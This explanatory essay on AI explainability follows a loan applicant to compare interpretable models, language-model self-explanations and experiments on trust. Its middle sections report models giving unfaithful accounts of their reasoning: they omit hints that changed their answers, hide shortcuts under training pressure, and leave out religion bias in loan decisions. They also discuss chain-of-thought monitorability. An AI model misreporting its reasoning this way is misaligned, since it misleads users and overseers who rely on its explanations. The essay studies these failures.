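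Making the models interpretable reduced their performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow as the researchers increased computing power a thousandfold. Larger models also matched human concepts better. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar open models, but those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which may explain part of the gap. These results undermine the assumption that large models must be opaque in every sense.

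A model's size and design are not reasons for its decision, even when the design shows which concepts contributed to it. If such a model advised against Mara's loan and showed that "financial hardship" contributed most, she would learn more than she could from the number of parameters. She would still have to ask whether she was in hardship and whether that should count against her.

### What people do with clear models

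Rudin expects people to find mistakes more easily in a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

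People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict, so the model was simulatable in practice as well as in theory. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than other participants followed the good predictions of the models they were shown. The first experiment also included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's predictions were much too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these errors.

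The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd apartments. When they added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference between clear models and black boxes essentially disappeared. The participants were laypeople with little at stake, and a trained auditor might do better. But the weights show only how much the model adds for a bathroom, so even an auditor would need knowledge of apartments to notice that an extra bathroom adds less value to a small one.

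Bell and colleagues also found that the type of model was a poor guide to what users understood. Participants could predict a model's outputs and identify its most important feature as well for black boxes as for interpretable models. People who saw a diagram of a decision tree often chose the feature at the top, whether or not it was the most important. Neither task required participants to judge whether an output was right.

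*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) examines what happens when specialists offer such facts to colleagues. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a large US company. A business within the company wanted to predict which car loan applicants lenders would approve, and a data scientist used a neural network to predict whether applicants' credit scores were above 500. He described the algorithm to the business team, who found the formulas overwhelming and did not trust the model enough even to try it. His director said he could name the algorithm and its strengths and weaknesses, but could not explain why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84.

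A few employees, mostly with technical backgrounds, found descriptions of the algorithms useful, but most employees wanted to know why the model made particular decisions. The data scientists replied that the models worked because they were complex, and suggested judging them by results. Passi and Jackson conclude that the models' complexity was "described and explained, but not justified". An account of how neural networks learn would not have revealed that the data scientist reached the network's 76% accuracy by deleting everyone whose recorded score was between 476 and 525, the cases closest to the threshold.

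People do say they prefer interpretable models. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) asked 320 people to rate imaginary uses of AI to plan meals and set prison sentences. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the process 2.4 for trustworthiness when the model was interpretable and 2.1 when it was a black box. Information about how developers trained and tested the model made a similar difference (2.4 against 2.0). Ratings were also slightly higher when data scientists built the model than when software built it automatically (2.3 against 2.1).

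These ratings only weakly support the idea that the class of model earns trust. Participants never saw a model, and the description of an interpretable one promised that a person could "understand exactly why a decision was made", so they may have been responding to the promise of reasons. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 1,511 people used real predictions about whether speed daters would want to meet again. Showing them which features mattered did not reliably make them follow the advice more, but showing them the actual outcomes did.

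### What class and complexity do tell, and to whom

A developer can tell from a model's class which patterns it can express. A plain linear model adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each feature, so it cannot count heavy credit use only against people on low incomes. If the bank wants to follow the officer's policy exactly, a developer would know to choose a different class of model.

An auditor can tell from the learning procedure whether training again on the same data would produce the same model, and from the model's size how much of the checking must rely on tests instead of reading the model itself. A court or hospital buying a system needs to know how its accuracy compares with that of interpretable models. Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, so that others could see how much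 the added complexity improves accuracy, if at all.

A simple model helps applicants when they have the model itself. One of Rudin's examples, a card that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years, has five lines, each worth one point or minus one, and a table that converts the total into a percentage. If Mara's bank published a card like that, she could enter her true credit use of 60%, compare the result with the bank's, and discover that its record was wrong. She could not do this if the bank told her only that it uses a simple points system.

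## When a model writes its own rationale

Suppose Mara's bank replaces its 400 trees with a large language model. The model reads her file, refuses the loan and writes her a letter: "You use 85% of your available credit. On an income of 30,000, you would have little left to pay an unexpected bill. Your postcode did not affect this decision."

Like the loan officer's rationale, this letter gives Mara a figure and a policy to dispute. But a plausible letter may not be faithful to what produced the refusal, and even if it is, there may be no one who has to defend it.

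### A plausible text

In *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Meske, Brenne and colleagues propose using language models to answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the AI decide?" In their example, a hospital system recommends reducing a patient's blood pressure medication. SHAP might attribute +0.12 to her age, −0.08 to her recent blood pressure and +0.15 to her kidney tests. A language model might instead write that her readings have been good for a month and her kidneys show some decline, so a lower dose would be gentler on them. A doctor can use this explanation, or object that a month of good readings is too short.

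The two explanations do not match. The written one omits age, which has the second-largest number. If positive numbers favour reducing the dose, her blood pressure counted against the reduction, yet the text cites her readings as a reason for it. The text may still be the better medical argument, but a doctor could not tell from it whether the system lowered the dose because of the patient's age.

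An explanation can become more plausible as it becomes less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain their predictions by editing the input so that the prediction would change. An edit was faithful if it changed the model's decision. Larger models produced more faithful edits. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people would cite, but less faithful.

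### Two ways to add 36 and 59

When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts another series of words. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that this output is not an explanation, because the second run has no access to the training data, parameters or activations behind the answer and so cannot report them. Sarkar calls the output an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to explain. Requesting the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but it does not give the model access to its own workings.

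Mistaking such texts for explanations can cause harm. Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. The reply was that they were real and could be found in legal databases.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of an unfaithful explanation. Researchers traced part of the computation inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it found the answer, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

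The same research counts against Sarkar's claim that a model's account cannot reflect its internal process even by accident. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the network too. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there. Written reasoning is therefore sometimes faithful, but a reader cannot tell when from the text alone. Inspecting the network is not yet a practical way to check a loan letter, because the method captured only a fraction of the computation and took hours of human work on prompts of a few dozen words.

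Sarkar's argument also applies better to explanations written after an answer than to reasoning written before it. Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they may need these steps to solve hard tasks. But as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, even a chain of thought that the model needs may omit some of what influenced the answer.

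### Hints that models leave out

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should include it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found the hint in the chain of thought in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a similar test, in which the rate was 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model.

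Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, most of them newer. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had little to do with how often it acknowledged the hint.

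These higher figures do not prove that models have become more faithful. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, had a rate of 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. The studies may also have differed in what they counted as an acknowledgement. A second way of grading Young's responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

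The type of hint also mattered.

| Hint | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models mentioned hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. A note in Mara's file that a senior colleague expects a refusal would be most like the professor's opinion, which the models left out almost half the time.

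Most acknowledgements were also missing from the final answer. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This matters to Mara because she receives only the letter. An auditor who could read both the letter and the chain of thought might find an influence that the letter omits.

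Training can make the chain of thought less informative too. One small training run that Google analysed put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its chain of thought, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes these findings from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

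### Explanations that help predict a model

A text that leaves something out may still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Five other models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure of faithfulness was

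gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people make such predictions too, but the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the similar questions.

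Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanation was more useful than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model explains its answers as an outside observer would. Sarkar could reply that the same parameters produce both the answer and the explanation, so the two may share tendencies without the model observing anything about itself. Even then, users would learn something about the model from its own explanation that they would not learn from another model's.

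But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who saw only the first answer could have found the principle respectable and expected the model to follow it.

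### Judging the text on its merits

Defenders of written rationales can reply that people can check an argument regardless of what produced it, as an appeal court can check a judge's opinion without knowing the judge's actual motives. Carrying the 1 proves that 36 + 59 = 95, even though Claude reached the answer another way. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) observe that people communicate successfully by putting thoughts into words, although no one can match each thought to a brain state. They argue that an explanation based only on a system's inputs and outputs can likewise help people decide what to do.

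Sarkar accepts much of this. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, not how the model produced it. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first say that it cannot and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

This defence works best when the argument settles the question, as it does in arithmetic. That seldom happens with loan decisions, where the same file may contain reasons to lend and reasons to refuse, so a fluent writer could defend either decision. A reviewer can confirm that the reasons in a refusal letter are relevant without learning what led to the refusal.

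Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application, explaining that the debt-to-income ratio was too serious a concern, but approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response mentioned religion.

A reviewer who saw only one of the responses might have accepted it. Comparing the two shows that the ratio cannot explain why one application succeeded and the other failed. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

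### Two loan files

Mara's bank could use the same method to test the letter's claim about her postcode. It would copy her file, change only the postcode to one in a wealthier area, and submit both versions. If the model refused the original and approved the copy, the claim would look false. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, so one pair of results would be weak evidence.

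Suppose the bank therefore tests 1,000 pairs of files, and compares two models that both write that postcodes play no part.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved only with the wealthier postcode | 60 | 40 |
| Approved only with the poorer postcode | 20 | 40 |
| Same decision for both files | 920 | 920 |
| Advantage of the wealthier postcode | 4 points | 0 points |

Each model changes its decision in 80 pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether such changes favour one side more than chance would explain. The result is (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20 for Model A and 0 for Model B. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

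Model A fails because postcodes influence some of its decisions, so its statement that they play no part is false as a general account of how it decides. The failure does not show that Mara should have got the loan, or that her postcode affected her refusal, since the decision was the same for both files in 920 pairs. But the bank can no longer honestly send out that statement unless it changes the model or removes postcodes from the files.

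Model B passes, which is evidence that it does not generally favour applicants from wealthier areas. The 80 decisions that changed may have changed at random. However, the postcode might help some applicants and harm as many others, so the bank should also submit each file twice without changing it and see whether about as many decisions change. Model B could also infer where people live from something else in the file, such as an employer's name.

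Passing also doesn't show whether the reasons the letter does give affected the decision. To find out whether credit use matters, the bank would have to change that figure. If even large changes in credit use never altered a decision, the letter would be citing a factor the model didn't use. A model could also pass all these tests while consistently applying a bad lending policy.

A bank that used the method of Arcuschin and colleagues would need to adapt it. They look for influences that a model doesn't mention, and they count dismissing a factor as mentioning it. If Model A always wrote, falsely, that postcodes played no part, their procedure would leave postcodes off its list of hidden biases, even though the false denial could mislead Mara more than saying nothing about postcodes would.

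### Who stands by the letter

Consistent behaviour is not the same as a commitment. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that people who give reasons undertake commitments. If these conflict with something else they accept, they may lose their entitlement to what they said and have to repair or withdraw it. Commitment therefore requires more than applying a reason to similar cases, because someone must also take responsibility when a conflict appears.

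*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) applies this standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad first pushed the model to use more morally loaded language, then asked it to assume a research finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said. Muhammad concludes that people can use such explanations as tools for exchanging reasons, but that the models are "not yet unambiguous participants" in that exchange.

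One answer from one model is weak evidence about language models in general, and people also avoid admitting that they were wrong. But a loan officer who abandons a stated policy may face consequences, while GPT-5.2 faced none comparable when it abandoned its principle about active measures.

The bank can take on the commitment itself by adopting the letter as its own, correcting the 85% when Mara proves it wrong, and applying the stated policy to the next applicant. It would then be answerable for the sentence about postcodes, so it would have a reason to run the two-file test before sending the letter. If it added a disclaimer that the letter might contain errors and refused to discuss it, Mara could examine the argument but couldn't hold anyone to it.

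## What experiments show about explanations and trust

People in Mara's position might trust the bank more after reading its letter, and that added trust might be unwarranted. Experiments can help tell warranted from unwarranted trust, depending on what they measure. Stated trust is what people report, usually by rating their confidence in a system. Researchers measure reliance by how often, or how closely, people follow the system's outputs. Final accuracy is how often people's final decisions are right.

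An explanation can change one of these without changing the others. As the example of Ruth and Owen showed, following an AI more often can make decisions worse. An experiment can detect this only if the AI is sometimes wrong and the researchers count right and wrong outputs separately. Several of the experiments with the most encouraging results did not do this.

### The average of ninety studies

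*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with explainability (0.196 squared). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.174 to 0.218, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak.

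The studies' results also varied widely around the average, and about 78% of that variation was beyond what sampling error would produce. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which implies that most of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability and trust are therefore almost unrelated in some settings.

Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. The pooled figure therefore mostly describes the trust people reported, and it does not show whether the systems they trusted were right. The correlation also does not establish that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more favorably. Experiments that vary the explanation can show whether it affects trust.

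### Explanations that raised stated trust

In the loan approval game of *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features, and 4.22 with an interactive explanation that people could query. These are big differences, but only 15 people took part, or three to four in each of the four conditions. If one person had rated the system two points higher, their group's average would have risen by at least half a point.

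The game included a good model, which was about 90% accurate, and a bad one, which was about 65% accurate. Participants were more accepting of the bad model when they could follow or challenge its reasoning, even though it was no more accurate. If that result holds up in a larger sample, it is a reason to worry about interactive explanations.

A much larger experiment asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Researchers in Dublin told some of them how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they learned how the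 AI worked, and to 4.33 if they learned how it had reached its recommendation.

Participants were not responding to a real ruling, so their responses could not be right or wrong. Fewer appeals are welcome when a ruling is sound, but an explanation that discourages people from appealing a mistaken one leaves the mistake in place. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues saw this danger in explanations that strengthen a decision-maker's authority without improving the decision.

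An explanation of how an AI works could be the same for everyone who comes before the court, like the bank's "gradient-boosted model with 400 trees". Yet this kind of explanation reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the AI's recommendation did. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust to people's sense that the court respected them. Courts should treat people with respect, but they can do so and still get the facts wrong.

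In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explained AI predictions using methods such as SHAP and LIME. Participants saw each chart once alone and once with a language model's written explanation of it. The written explanation raised trust in the AI prediction by 0.26 points, to 4.01 out of 5. This is a modest effect, equal to 0.39 standard deviations of the changes in individual participants' ratings. It appeared in all seven scenarios, and Truss and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, so it is better evidence than the loan game.

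However, the texts contained more than explanations, because the researchers had asked the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. In a scenario about finding faulty circuit boards, participants read that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Someone who trusted the prediction more after reading this may have been responding to the evidence of performance.

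### Feeling that one understands

Truss and colleagues found that the texts also raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96. Their analysis suggests that the texts increased trust partly by making people feel that they understood the model. This would be reassuring if people who feel that they understand a model usually do understand it.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each line A or B. The AI labelled a line A if one stretch of it contained a peak and B if that stretch contained a valley. Similar peaks and valleys elsewhere on the line did not affect the label. A highlight showed which stretch mattered, but participants had to work out for themselves what to look for there.

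The researchers then shifted the highlight for some groups so that it only partly covered the right stretch. Everyone practiced on 20 lines with feedback, then made 20 predictions without feedback. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | AI's labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

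Even with perfect explanations, some people learned the rule while others stayed close to guessing. With highlights that were 70% correct or worse, nobody scored above 75%. The difference in scores between highlights that were 100% correct and 85% correct could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether small errors in an explanation matter.

People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were completely correct. Participants who saw faulty highlights could not rely on their sense of understanding to tell whether they had understood. Users of LIME or SHAP may have the same problem, since both methods gave a lot of weight to irrelevant features in Katakam's test.

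An older experiment suggests that an explanation may raise stated trust even if it has no content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) applied the idea of Langer's photocopier study to a program that recommends meals. Thirty people received real explanations, empty ones or none, and the empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With roughly ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference, but it shows why a rise in stated trust is poor evidence that people have been given a reason to trust the system.

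### When ratings and behaviour part

Stated trust would still be useful if it predicted what people do. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, measured both stated trust and behavior. They asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to real software. For three changes, participants saw only the AI's recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of its reasons, and for the remaining three, they saw the reasons and detailed explanations attached to particular lines of code.

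| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Recommendations followed | 67% | 89% | 77% |

People said they trusted the most detailed version most, but they followed the shorter one more often. The drop from 89% to 77% could be due to chance, and a fault in how the software assigned tasks made some code changes appear more often in one condition than another. The evidence for the difference between 67% and 89% is stronger.

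Gao and colleagues suggest that the details gave people more to object to. Every comment that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning came from the version with details. One participant found the argument plausible but noticed that it contradicted the recommendation, and so overruled the recommendation. People ought to treat a rationale this way, but every recommendation in this experiment matched what the software project had decided, so anyone who disagreed was counted as wrong. Close scrutiny could therefore only lower accuracy, though it might have raised accuracy if some recommendations had been bad.

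*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did include bad outputs. At Saarland University, 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five features, including the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When a score was too low, the researchers skewed the chart to match. For example, it might show English skills lowering the score of an applicant whose CV described them as fluent. Hunsicker and colleagues expected people to compare the chart with the CV and realise that something was wrong.

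When the scores were wrong, people who saw the charts kept their own ratings closer to those scores than people who did not see the charts. When the scores were right, the charts made little difference. The charts increased people's sense of understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5 but hardly affected stated trust, so a researcher using only a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the charts were harmless.

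On average, people's ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points and from the right ones by 15, which suggests that many of them noticed a problem. The harmful effect of the charts appeared in an exploratory analysis that the team ran after finding no support for its main hypothesis about explanations. This result needs to be replicated, although it fits Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that people who could see a model's weights were less likely to correct its worst errors.

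### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors might do better than the public, because they can compare an explanation with their own knowledge, as Ribeiro and colleagues expected. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases, sometimes with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

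On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing a sound model's predictions with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Seeing the biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. When they also saw explanations that could have revealed the bias, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below their unaided accuracy. The explanations may have helped slightly, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

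The people who used LIME to find the newsgroup classifier's fault were looking for one, while the clinicians were diagnosing patients. Explanations that help a developer check whether a model is sound will not necessarily help a doctor decide one case, because the two tasks are different.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The same kind of explanation can do badly on one task and well on another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people visual puzzles and logic questions. In the puzzles, people chose which of eight panels completed a pattern of shapes. The logic questions came from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and required people to analyse a written argument.

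In one experiment, explanations made students more confident in their answers but not more accurate. The 27 students answered up to 16 puzzles on their own, and could change each answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

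Cohen and colleagues then ran two larger experiments, one on each kind of problem, with 20 people in each group. Everyone answered ten questions. In the groups with AI support, the AI was right on six questions and wrong on four, so

final accuracy = 0.6 × share of right answers followed + 0.4 × share of wrong answers corrected

To correct an answer, people had to reject the AI's choice and find the right one, which is harder than overriding a yes-or-no diagnosis. Some groups saw an explanation written by a language model, while others saw the probability the AI gave each option.

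| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

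On the puzzles, people with written explanations corrected 13 of 80 wrong answers, and people with probabilities corrected 30 of 80. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems that the explanations made the AI's mistakes harder to notice. Cohen and colleagues' comparison of all the groups with AI support gave p = .055, which means that if the type of support made no difference, chance would produce a spread at least that large about once in 18 experiments. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. Final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups with AI support, though all of them did far better than people working alone, who scored 24.6%.

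The logic questions gave a clearer result. Anyone could have scored 60% by accepting every answer from the AI. Only the group that saw the language model's explanations did better, and its lead in accuracy over each of the other groups was far too large to be due to chance. This group corrected 38 of the 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 in the group that saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were merely persuasive would have led people to accept more of the wrong answers as well as more of the right ones.

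People still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. The evidence about corrections is also less certain than the evidence about accuracy, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for both, which may be a mistake. But the experiment counts against the view that written explanations only make people more gullible.

### The cost of checking

The leading account of these mixed results is that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer if checking does not seem worth it. Earlier researchers had often blamed overreliance on biases in human thinking.

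In five experiments, 731 participants had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to follow. They did not reduce it on easy mazes, where people could check the AI's answer without an explanation.

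To illustrate this account, suppose someone earns £1 for each right answer, believes that the AI is wrong one time in five, and can always find the right answer by checking. Checking is then worth 20p on average. If the effort feels like a cost of 30p, it makes sense to accept the AI's answer without checking. An explanation that cuts this cost to 10p makes checking worthwhile.

But the explanation might also make the AI seem more competent. If the person believes it is wrong only one time in twenty, checking is worth only 5p, and they will accept the answer even though checking has become easier. So an explanation can reduce overreliance by making checking easier, or increase it by making checking seem unnecessary. Which effect is stronger depends on the task and the explanation.

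This fits Cohen and colleagues' results fairly well. Someone with a logic question can read the AI's argument next to the original text and look for a step that does not follow. With a visual puzzle, they have to turn the written explanation back into shapes and positions, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. The researchers suggest that having both the logic question and its explanation in words helped. They add that the models, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities also differed between the two tasks, so their experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

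The circuit boards in Truss and colleagues' scenario are another good fit. The scenario's figures came from experiments by Senoner and colleagues, in which coloured maps showed factory inspectors where the AI had detected a fault. An inspector can then examine that part of the board in seconds. A coloured area on a chest X-ray looks similar, but a clinician may still have to interpret the whole image to decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

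People also seem to save effort by reading selectively. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted which students would drop out of university. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the final choice. They took a little over half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

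Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations to check who was reading, and 87% of the people they tested this way missed it. They concede that they hid it too well. It also appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Skimming is sensible in such cases, but it means that an explanation is least likely to help people notice a mistake when they and the AI have both made it.

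The Saarland experiment is harder to explain. The charts told people which five facts to look up, and the CV was on the same page, so checking should have taken little effort. A defender of the account could reply that participants gained nothing by being accurate, or that the charts made the system seem more competent. Either may be true, but Hunsicker and colleagues did not measure the effort or the expected benefit. Unless researchers measure both in advance, they can make the account fit almost any result by adjusting either afterwards.

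How easy a claim is to check also depends on who is checking it. If the bank tells Mara that it recorded her credit use as 85%, she can compare this with her own statements in a minute. The loan officer sees the same figure but has nothing to compare it with unless somebody contacts Mara or requests a new credit report. The bank's claim about missed payments is easier for the loan officer to check than for Mara.

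### Small groups, students and short tasks

Most of these experiments were small for what they tested. With 20 people in a group and four wrong answers for each to correct, a few attentive participants could noticeably change the share of mistakes corrected. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate beforehand how many people they needed, and they advise caution where they found no difference. In groups this small, the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that two kinds of explanation work equally well.

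The participants were also in a different position from people who use AI in high-risk decisions. Cohen and colleagues recruited science and technology students, while Truss and colleagues and Baer and colleagues recruited members of the public through an online platform. Only 75 of the 128 people in Truss and colleagues' main analysis passed all the checks for attention and honesty. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were experts, but they diagnosed written cases, so their mistakes could not harm a patient.

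Researchers also made the AI wrong far more often than a hospital or bank would tolerate. It was wrong on 40% of the questions in Cohen and colleagues' larger experiments and about half of the applicants in the Saarland study. This gave them enough mistakes to count, but people may become less watchful when mistakes are rare. By the calculation above, a lower error rate also reduces the expected benefit of checking, so overreliance could be worse in practice than in the laboratory.

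Almost all of the experiments put people in the loan officer's position rather than Mara's. The court study is the main exception, but its participants only imagined losing. Someone who has really been refused a loan has more to gain from checking the bank's letter than a participant who is paid a few pounds.

Finally, the tasks were short. Half of Baer and colleagues' participants finished in about 12 minutes, and the Saarland study took 13 minutes on average. A doctor who uses the same system for a year can find out which patients it was wrong about and learn when its explanations are worth reading, but these experiments were too short to show whether doctors do this.

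## What each stakeholder needs explained in medicine, credit, justice and public services

The loan officer has to accept the model's output or overrule it, while Mara can correct her record, complain, pay off some debt and reapply, or try another bank. An explanation is meant to help someone make a particular choice, so one that helps the officer may be no use to Mara.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) applies this principle to public services, drawing on more than a hundred projects. Its main example is a model that warns police departments which officers are at risk of misconduct or unjustified force. The model's developer has to decide whether it needs repair. An investigation may rule an incident unjustified long after it happened, so a model trained on the complete files can learn from rulings that it will not have when it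 makes predictions. The developer can find this fault if such a ruling ranks high on a list of the features the model relies on.

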